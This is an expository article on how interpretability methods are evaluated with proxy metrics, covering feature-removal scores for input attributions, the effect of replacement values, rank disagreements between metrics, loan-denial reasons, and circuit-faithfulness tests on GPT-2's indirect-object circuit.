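# How interpretability methods are validated with metrics they define

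## What an interpretability method claims and why it is hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a neural network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the training procedure that adjusts these numbers, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows, and reading the parameters one at a time reveals very little. Interpretability methods turn some part of this arithmetic into a form people can follow, such as a list of the inputs that mattered or a diagram of the components involved.

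An interpretability method's result may be wrong. The obvious check is to compare it with the correct answer, called the ground truth, but nobody has the ground truth for almost all the networks that people care about. Researchers therefore score their methods with substitute measures, often ones they designed themselves. How much such a score proves depends first on what the method claims.

### Four kinds of explanation

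An attribution gives each part of a model's input a number for how much it mattered to one output. United States law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed taking those reasons from an attribution. Suppose the notice names a short credit history and high card balances. This could mean that the applicant would have got the loan without these two problems, or that these two problems were enough for a rejection, whatever else was in the application. An applicant with five serious problems might fit the second description but not the first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the attribution itself doesn't determine which reading is right, and that each reading requires a different test.

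Other explanations concern the inside of the network. When a network processes an input, its components produce intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training. A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as a passage being about the colour blue. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each unit it learns is called a latent and may or may not match a feature of the original network.

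Calling a latent "the blue feature" makes two claims, by the definition in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The latent should be active when the text is about blue, and turning it up or down should push the output towards or away from blue. A latent could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. Even one that passes both may not be the only place where the network represents blue.

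A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out some task. For example, if a letter mentions "Doctor Okafor" and the word "Doctor" appears again a page later, a language model will tend to predict "Okafor" next. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this behaviour to two kinds of attention head, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One kind writes into each position a record of the word before it, so the position of "Okafor" holds a record of "Doctor". When "Doctor" appears again, the other kind finds the position with the matching record and copies its word forward. Researchers usually claim that a circuit's behaviour survives if the rest of the network loses its information, and breaks down if the circuit loses its own. Larger networks rarely give such a clean result, because several routes through the network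 may do the same job.

A finding of this sort can be explained in words. Someone collects the pictures on which a latent is most active, sees tall, silky dogs with narrow heads, and writes "borzoi detector". This label is a prediction that, on pictures nobody has looked at yet, the latent will be active for borzois and inactive for greyhounds.

### Taking something away

Many tests of these claims rest on ablation. The experimenter replaces the value of an input feature or an internal component, so that the information it carried is gone, and runs the network again. The effect of ablating a part S on an input x is

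effect(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

where M is some number read off the output. If a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.80, and at 0.55 with a different value for the card balance, the effect of the card balance is 0.25.

The formula does not specify which replacement value to use. A network needs a number for every input, so the card balance cannot simply be left out. A balance of zero means that the applicant owes nothing, which is a very good sign and not missing information. Using the average balance among all customers makes the applicant ordinary in this respect, and using another applicant's balance makes the test a comparison between two people. These three values can give different effects for the same fact about the same person, and none of them is correct in general.

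Redundancy can also make ablation misleading. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a film review that reads "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." A sentiment classifier still classifies the review as positive after any one of the three adjectives is deleted. Ablating one word at a time would therefore make each adjective seem unimportant, even though together they determine the classification.

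### Faithful and plausible explanations

Asking people which explanations are best doesn't show whether a method works, because people can be convinced by an explanation that misdescribes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but doesn't describe what the model did. The judge might have been more cautious if the explanation had been less convincing.

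People cannot score faithfulness by inspection, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

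### From proxy metric to validation

With no ground truth and no role for human judgement, researchers use a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for faithfulness. Typically, they adopt a notion of what makes a part of the input or the network important and build a method around it. They then choose or invent a metric that captures some property a good explanation should have. They may tune the method on that metric, or the method and the metric may rest on the same notion of importance from the start. When the method scores well, they report the score as evidence that its explanations are correct.

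Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the last step "validation metric substitution". They examined ten papers on the internal mechanisms of networks and found that five used a validation metric to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify the claim. Three more did this in part, with caveats. The other two, which kept the metric separate from the causal assumptions, were both about how such metrics fail. Lin and Liu picked this small sample by hand and one person coded it, so it does not show how common the practice is.

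Inconsistent vocabulary makes methods harder to check. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, so two methods can both score highly on "fidelity" without having passed the same test. Barez and colleagues leave open a deeper question, whether a network has a single correct explanation. Several descriptions, at different levels of detail, may fit the same causal evidence.

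### When two metrics disagree

If proxy metrics all measured faithfulness, they should rank methods in roughly the same order. Zhou and Shah compared several attribution methods on a film-review classifier. The plain gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in the prediction. LIME and SHAP both estimate a word's contribution across many partial versions of the sentence. The table gives all the methods' scores on two metrics. Comprehensiveness deletes words cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the fall in the prediction. Deletion rank correlation checks whether the words a method ranks highest are also the ones that change the prediction most when deleted individually.

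| Method | Comprehensiveness | Rank | Deletion rank correlation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 1 | 0.527 | 2 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 2 | 0.369 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 3 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 4 | 0.162 | 4 |

LIME does better than occlusion on comprehensiveness but worse on deletion rank correlation. This is a rank reversal, which occurs when two metrics, or two settings of one metric, rank the same pair in opposite orders. SHAP and occlusion also reverse, while the other four pairs keep their order. Shanklin and colleagues define reversal for two explanations of a single output, and prove that comprehensiveness and two other common metrics can each reverse the order that another gives.

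Rank correlation sums up the agreement between two whole orderings. Spearman's version takes the difference d between each method's two ranks and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n methods. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Here the differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares sum to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The figure needs some care with so few methods. Had only the top two changed places, ρ would be 0.8, which sounds like good agreement between two metrics that name different winners.

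### How closely the metric is tied to the method

Occlusion scores a perfect 1.000 because the method and the metric measure the same thing. Occlusion defines a word's importance as how much the network's output changes when the word is deleted, and the metric compares that importance with the same change, so even a network that had learned nothing would produce a score of 1.000.

Similarly, when a method is optimised for the metric used to evaluate it, a good score shows that the optimisation worked. Zhou and Shah wrote a search that tries different word orderings and keeps those that score best on a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measures how well the top words alone preserve the prediction. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, well above LIME, and took slightly less time. The same problem applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to reconstruct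 activations from few latents and then compare on reconstruction and sparsity.

Zhou and Shah's search optimised the metric on which it scored 0.740, so that score is not evidence that its explanations are good. They may still be, because the search also did slightly better than LIME on a metric it had not optimised, the share of words one must delete to change the model's decision (25.2% against 28.1%). It did worse than LIME on deletion rank correlation.

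A method and a metric can also be tied more loosely, by sharing an assumption. LIME and SHAP estimate which words matter by measuring what happens when words are missing, and comprehensiveness scores them by removing words. The plain gradient method removes nothing, and it comes last on comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah also tested the methods on models for which they knew in advance which words mattered, because they had altered the training data so that a model could succeed only by using words they had inserted. When they inserted whole sentences into reviews of both classes, the gradient method placed 70% of the inserted words at the top of its list, against 72% for LIME and 61% for SHAP. In one of the tests with single inserted words, it scored 51%, against 100% for both LIME and SHAP. Its last place on comprehensiveness therefore reflects both real weakness and a mismatch between method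 and metric, and the score cannot separate the two.

Adding more metrics doesn't solve the problem if they share the same assumption. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the same problem in criminal justice, where tools that predict reoffending use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Two such tools will probably agree, but their agreement is falsely reassuring because both miss the crimes that never led to an arrest.

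At best, the metric is independent of the method and is only noisy. More data can help with noise, because random errors tend to cancel in an average, but it can't remove an assumption that the metric and the method share. Whether a metric is circular also depends on the method being tested. Deletion rank correlation, for example, is worthless as a test of occlusion but provides some information about gradients.

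### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long distinguished these two kinds of error. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. Repeated measurements of a person with a ruler contain small random errors, but their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men by more, so averaging a thousand profiles gives a stable but wrong answer. As an example of unreliability, Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model of teaching quality that scored a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

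Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these ideas to pixel attributions for images. They asked whether a metric ranks attribution methods consistently from one image to the next, since repeating the same computation on one attribution would just give the same score. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest value for any metric across 10,000 images was 0.48. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences between images, since one method could suit pictures of frogs and another pictures of ships. But a ranking based on averages is then little help in choosing which attribution to trust for a new image. They tested a single network and warn against generalising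 from it.

Reliability is necessary for a metric to be valid, but not sufficient. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector among the methods they compared. This simple filter outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network, so it cannot be a faithful account of the network's reasoning. Yet it ranked at or near the top on a metric that removes the supposedly least important pixels first, whether the removed pixels were replaced with an average colour or a random one. To measure validity directly, they would have needed to know the true importance of every pixel. They tried to create images for which this was known by generating them from explicit rules, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex ones.

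## Scoring input attributions by removing features

The most common way to score an attribution is to remove the input features it ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a dog. The experimenter sorts the pixels by attribution, replaces the top 1% with grey, runs the network again and records the new probability. The experimenter then repeats this with the next 1% until the whole picture is grey. These probabilities form the deletion curve. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones the network relied on, the curve drops early, so a small area under it counts as good. To produce the insertion curve, the experimenter starts with every pixel replaced and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. The probability should then rise early, so a large area under the curve counts as good.

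Write S_k for the k highest-ranked of d features and M, as before, for the number read off the output. The two areas are

deletion = (1/d) Σ M(x with S_k replaced)

insertion = (1/d) Σ M(x with everything except S_k replaced)

with both sums running from k = 1 to k = d.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a single set of features R, called a rationale, such as the top five words of a review.

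comprehensiveness(R) = M(x) − M(x with R replaced)

sufficiency(R) = M(x) − M(x with everything except R replaced)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on R. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that R alone nearly preserves the prediction. Averaging comprehensiveness over S_1, ..., S_d gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). AOPC equals M(x) minus the deletion area, so the two metrics rank attributions identically for any one input.

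All of these metrics use only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the sizes of the numbers:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of (φ·I − [M(x) − M(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a perturbation, the list of amounts subtracted from each feature. The experimenter chooses the distribution from which I is drawn. The product φ·I is the predicted fall in the output, and the square bracket holds the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better because it means the predicted falls are closer to the actual ones.

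Papers use the name "deletion curve" for different calculations. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula for a deletion curve that removes the lowest-ranked features first. If both curves use the same replacement value, the paper's deletion area is 1 minus its insertion area. The more common deletion curve removes the highest-ranked features first, and its results can contradict those from insertion.

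### A small model on which the metrics disagree

Take a model with three inputs and the score

M = 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.3·C

All three inputs are 1, so M is 0.9, and removing an input sets it to 0. A and B are redundant because either one alone is enough to add the 0.6.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the rationales {A} and {C} differently. The full score is 0.9. Keeping only A leaves 0.6, and keeping only C leaves 0.3, so their sufficiency values are 0.3 and 0.6. Lower is better, so {A} ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing A doesn't change the score, because B still contributes 0.6, while removing C lowers it by 0.3. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so {C} ranks higher on that metric, by 0.3 to 0. Both calculations are correct, because A alone is enough for most of the score, but the score doesn't depend on A when B is present.

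Deletion and insertion can also disagree about whole rankings. The order C, A, B has a better deletion area than A, C, B (0.4 versus 0.5) but a worse insertion area (0.7 versus 0.8). No ranking is best for deletion at every length either, because the most damaging single feature to remove is C, but the most damaging pair is A and B. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the smaller ones, a condition that can fail when features are redundant.

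We can compare the infidelity of two attributions for A, B and C. The first, (0.6, 0, 0.3), credits A and C, while the second, (0, 0, 0.3), credits only C.

| Removed | Actual fall | Squared error of (0.6, 0, 0.3) | Squared error of (0, 0, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

If the experimenter removes one feature at a time, crediting C alone has an average error of 0, compared with 0.12 for crediting A and C. If the experimenter removes A and B together, crediting A and C is better, with an error of 0 compared with 0.36. The two attributions tie at 0.09 when all four removals are equally likely. The ranking therefore depends on whether A and B are removed together in more or less than a quarter of the trials, and the model does not determine that proportion.

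A weaker check is whether the attributions add up to the total fall from removing all the features, here 0.9. The attribution (0.6, 0, 0.3) passes, but so does (0.9, 0, 0), which gives C no credit. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods guarantee this sum by construction, so they pass trivially.

Møller and colleagues train a network to produce attributions with good insertion and deletion areas. The network ranks the pixels of each training image, the training procedure keeps a random number of the top-ranked ones, and the loss measures how far the classifier's output moves. They openly assume that these areas measure something useful. Their method also does well on some other metrics and passes a test that randomises the classifier's parameters. As with Zhou and Shah's search, these results matter more than the score the method was trained to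 improve.

### The replacement value

Tomsett and colleagues showed in 2019 that the choice of replacement value could change which method scored best. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, scored best with the dataset's average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours.

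The paper suggests this is because average-coloured pixels along the outline of a frog change the outline's contrast but leave it visible, while random colours break it up. Random colours also made the rankings less consistent from picture to picture. With all other settings the same, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.48 with the average colour to 0.22 with random colours.

The order of removal mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the ranking of the methods roughly reversed. Removing these pixels first helps to explain the edge detector's high rank, because the detector gives low attributions to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas the average colour destroys little information. Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than a random order. Both give negative attributions to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the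 experiment removed those pixels first. However, the two methods beat a random order on the 1,600 pictures that the network classified with less confidence.

Even a linear model has this problem, so the complexity of neural networks can't be the only cause. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) work out which attributions get the best deletion score on such a model. Take M = 3A + B, with A at 0.1 and B at 1. Replacing A with zero lowers M by 0.3, while replacing B with zero lowers it by 1, so B should rank first. Gradient × input and occlusion both rank it first.

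Now suppose that the experimenter subtracts random noise between 0 and 1 from a feature instead. Its starting value no longer matters, and the average fall is half its weight, or 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A should come first, and the plain gradient, which looks only at the weights, becomes the best method. (Picard and colleagues state this result for added noise. Their proof needs the opposite sign, since adding a positive amount to A raises the output, and a good deletion score requires a fall.)

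Their main experiment used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 14,000 attributions from a range of methods. They scored these with eleven replacement values, including black, the average and median colours, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking by deletion changed so much with the replacement value that they consider it unreliable for comparing methods. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, a network with a different design, over 6,000 attributions and nine replacement values.

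Some researchers deal with this by averaging scores over several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, averages every metric over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. It also reports insertion minus deletion as an overall measure of faithfulness. Picard and colleagues had already tested that difference with twelve methods and ten replacement values, and its rankings of the methods were still unstable. Averaging over three replacements is less arbitrary than choosing one, but the result still depends on which three are used, and it hides any cases where the ranking reverses from one replacement to another.

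### Inputs unlike the training data

When the output falls after features are removed, the network may have lost information it was using, or the altered input may be so unlike its training data that the output means little. For example, a photograph of a dog with 3,000 scattered grey pixels is unlike ordinary photographs.

Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance, in the network's activations, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score instead came from fairly normal images early in the process.

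They also found that, on ResNet50, insertion ranked the methods much more consistently than deletion across the eleven replacement values. This may not count in insertion's favour, because the stable ranking may mostly reflect how the network handles strange images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and a method scores well if it makes the image recognisable again in few steps.

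An ideal replacement would remove all the information while keeping the image ordinary, but none of the eleven did both. Those that weakened the network's outputs most also produced the most unusual images. ResNet50 confidently classified even some images made entirely of replacement pixels.

Filling the gap with a generative model makes the picture look natural, but the model can put back the feature that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The attribution correctly highlights the snow, the experimenter removes it, and the generative model fills the hole with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

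One proposal for replacing removed features is to search for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer close to zero. This image balanced removing information and staying near the training data better than existing replacements did. But each network needs its own image, so a comparison between two networks would use two different replacements.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another approach, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It computes attributions for all the training images, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network of the same design from the same starting point on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity cannot explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the replaced pixels must have held information that the new network could not recover.

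Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments because it takes a lot of computation and scores a method as a whole rather than individual attributions. More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. Suppose features A and B always agree in the training data, and the original network used only A. An attribution that credits A is correct. But when the experimenter removes A and retrains, the new network learns to use B, accuracy barely drops, and the attribution gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures whether the information was available elsewhere in the data, which may have little to do with what the original network did.

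The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an attribution outlines a bird precisely, a retrained network can learn that a bird-shaped patch means "bird". Remove and Debias (ROAD) is designed to avoid both this leak and the computation needed for retraining. It keeps the original network and fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed region harder to detect. The filled image is closer to a normal one, but the result again depends on how the pixels are replaced.

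*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) removes words from text only partly. Its version of comprehensiveness sets each number in a word's vector to zero with a probability equal to the word's attribution, so more important words lose more of their content. This version can also distinguish between two attributions that select the same top words but disagree about which of them mattered most, whereas the ordinary version gives both the same score. The partial version scored the real attribution higher than random explanations in 53% of cases, compared with 39% for the ordinary one. Researchers using it also have to decide how to scale attributions into probabilities.

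### Comparing scores across models

Researchers compare models' AOPC scores to find out whether one model is easier to explain than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies at leading venues that did this. They argue that the comparison is invalid because the range of possible scores differs between models.

Two of their toy models each have four inputs, all present. The OR model scores 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. The AND model uses the same weights but requires both inputs of each pair. In the OR model, the first removal never lowers the score, because the other input of the pair remains. The best possible order removes the first pair and then the second. After each removal, the score has fallen by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which averages 0.6. In the AND model, removing either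 input of a pair eliminates that pair's whole contribution, and even the worst possible order averages 0.65. The best attribution for the OR model therefore scores below the worst one for the AND model.

In linear models too, the score of an exactly correct attribution depends on the model's weights. It is 0.75 for a model with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, but 0.90 for one with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, only because the second model relies on fewer inputs.

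Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both correct attributions for the linear models now score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the words can be removed, and a twelve-word text has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, a beam search approximates the limits by building orders one word at a time and keeping only the most promising candidates at each step. A hundred-word text took about a minute on a fast processor. News articles needed 1,000 candidates at each step instead of 5.

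On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so an unnormalised score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after rescaling using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when every pair keeps its order. When models were ranked by comprehensiveness, the correlation was 0.25 on news articles, meaning that rescaling changed the ranking substantially, and 0.93 on long film reviews. The rankings of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 or more on all five datasets.

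Rescaling has a smaller effect within a model because, for any one input, it subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another, which cannot change the order of the scores. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because each input is rescaled with its own limits.

Normalising makes scores comparable but doesn't change what the metric measures. A score of 1 means that no other order would do better on this metric with this replacement value, but the metric may still measure the wrong thing. Large differences between models also remain after normalising. On long Yelp reviews, the strongest attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the method's assumptions suit one model better than the other, but they have not tested this.

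### Seventeen methods under twenty metrics

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC to test how much all these choices matter in practice. They ran 17 attribution methods on photographs, medical 3D scans and 3D point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data, producing 326,790 attributions and 378,000 scores. Of their 20 metrics, eleven concern faithfulness, six measure whether an attribution stays stable under small changes, and three measure how concise it is.

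The table shows where six methods ranked among the 17 on photographs, according to five of the faithfulness metrics. Region perturbation removes blocks of pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and IROF removes whole segments of the image.

| Method | Region perturbation | Insertion | IROF | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| ScoreCAM | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
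| Raw attention | 13 | 7 | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| LIME | 16 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 16 |

Four methods each rank first on at least one of the five metrics. Raw attention, which scores each part of the image by how strongly a transformer's components draw on it, is first on infidelity and last on IROF. The benchmark's design may explain some of this disagreement, since the attention methods run only on transformers while the other methods' ranks combine three kinds of network. But it cannot explain why occlusion ranks 3rd on region perturbation and 12th on insertion.

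Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed about a method's rank more than random rankings would. For Expected Gradients and two other methods, they usually did. For occlusion, gradient × input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, agreement was significantly better than random in only about 27% of cases. The test has little power with so few metrics, so failing it does not prove that the ranks were random. Agreement also does not mean that a method is good. KernelSHAP was among the methods with the most agreement, but most of the faithfulness metrics ranked it near the bottom on photographs.

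Faithfulness metrics disagree on images, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that they also disagree on tabular data, the kind that lenders use.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, averaging the ranks and reporting their spread. By that standard, Expected Gradients does consistently well on faithfulness and stability, and they suggest it as a first choice. Rankings also carried over well between datasets and network designs, though not between kinds of data. Averaging ranks is a sensible way to avoid picking the one metric that favours a preferred method. But the average depends on which metrics are included, and several of the eleven are variants of the same removal test, so that test counts several times.

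### Choosing a metric for a use

Shanklin and colleagues respond differently, arguing that these metrics do not all measure a single quantity called "faithfulness" more or less well. An attribution does not specify a claim about the model, so each metric has to supply one through three choices. The comparison specifies which altered inputs to run. The assessment specifies which model responses count as favourable. The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one score.

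| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | How far the output falls | One value |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How little the output falls | One value |
| Insertion | The top features alone, at every size | How high the output is | Mean |
| Infidelity | The input after random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted fall | Mean |
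| Faithfulness correlation | The input without a random set of features | The fall, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |

They show that eight existing metrics fit this pattern exactly, with every ranking preserved. ROAR does not fit the pattern because it changes the model as well as the input.

The model with A, B and C supports their reading. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in that example even though it has no noise, so they can't just be noisy measurements of one quantity. It makes little sense to ask which metric is right before deciding whether the explanation claims that A was enough or that A was necessary.

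Shanklin and colleagues' account fits some of the other evidence less well. When ResNet50 gives a confident label to an image of pure noise, the experimenter has tried to remove information and failed, rather than chosen a different meaning of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the replacement value can be either a substantive choice or a measurement error, depending on the setting. The rank changes in LATEC and in Picard and colleagues' experiments probably reflect both, and a justification based on use can only address the substantive choices.

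Shanklin and colleagues use loan rejection notices to show how an explanation's intended use can settle these choices. The Wells Fargo procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It switches factors, such as credit history, from the reference values to the applicant's in every order, and averages how much each factor raises the predicted risk. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. They prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation.

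A denial notice should explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving the loan, and show where the applicant fell short. The natural reference profile is therefore someone who only just qualified. One of the example methods in the regulation's official interpretation makes a similar comparison, using the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

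Factors that work together are harder to score. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the model measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, independently. The procedure gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet fixing the heavy credit use alone would remove the whole 4, more than fixing either of the listed factors. If the heavy credit use were an error in the applicant's file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

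Scoring some possible notices with the two simplest metrics shows what is at stake.

| Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if both are fixed | Log-odds added by these two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, heavy credit use | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | 4 |

A notice that names missed payments and heavy credit use scores best on comprehensiveness, since fixing these would help the applicant most. The notice that the bank's procedure produces scores best on sufficiency, since the two factors it names hurt the application most by themselves.

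Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking the factors in a notice by the effect of fixing each one also fails. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, as with A and B earlier, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

They leave open how to treat joint effects and do not try to justify the procedure's assessment or aggregation rule. They also do not test whether applicants who receive one kind of notice correct more errors or improve their applications more than those who receive another. The regulation does not prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons. A lender could defend either of the first two notices in the table, but the rejected applicant would see only one of them.

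## Scoring circuits by ablating the rest of the model

Researchers test a circuit much as they test a rationale for sufficiency, but they ablate components inside the network rather than parts of the input. They replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, run the network, and check whether it still does the task. Much of what is known about this test comes from one circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

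### The indirect-object circuit

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must finish a sentence that breaks off just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. GPT-2 gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the correct name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and that GPT-2 preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them.

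They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads responsible for it. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that information to direct attention away from the repeated name, so that a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name, and backup heads, which copy the name only when the experimenter ablates the usual name movers.

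To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which here meant replacing each activation outside the circuit with its average over a set of other inputs. They rejected zero as the replacement value because it is arbitrary and because later components may rely on an activation's usual level as a constant offset. The other inputs, called ABC sentences, follow the same templates but contain three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Because no name occurs twice, the averages hold no information about which name to leave out, but they preserve what the sentences share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next.

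The score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

circuit faithfulness = 100% × (average logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (average logit difference of the full model)

A score of 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name as strongly as the full model's does, and a negative score means that it favors the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the original result was 87%, and they reran the test in several ways.

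Circuit faithfulness is a proxy metric because it compares outputs, and a circuit could produce the right output without containing the mechanism the model normally uses. The 87% also depends on more than the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs, the other main type of component, running as normal. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, GPT-2 could no longer do the task.

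### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can do the task and still leave out parts that the model uses, or include parts that it doesn't, so Wang and colleagues added two more criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and C∖K is circuit C after the experimenter also ablates a set of components K.

- C is faithful if |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
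- C is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is a set K of its other components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness means that ablating the same components should affect the circuit and the full model equally. A circuit without the backup heads fails this test because ablating the name movers leaves it with nothing to replace them, while the backup heads keep the full model working. Minimality means that each component makes a difference, at least after some set K of the others has been ablated. If the test didn't ablate K first, a component with a working duplicate would look useless.

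A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million possible sets K, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups such as the name movers, and sets built by a search that adds one component at a time to maximize the gap. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

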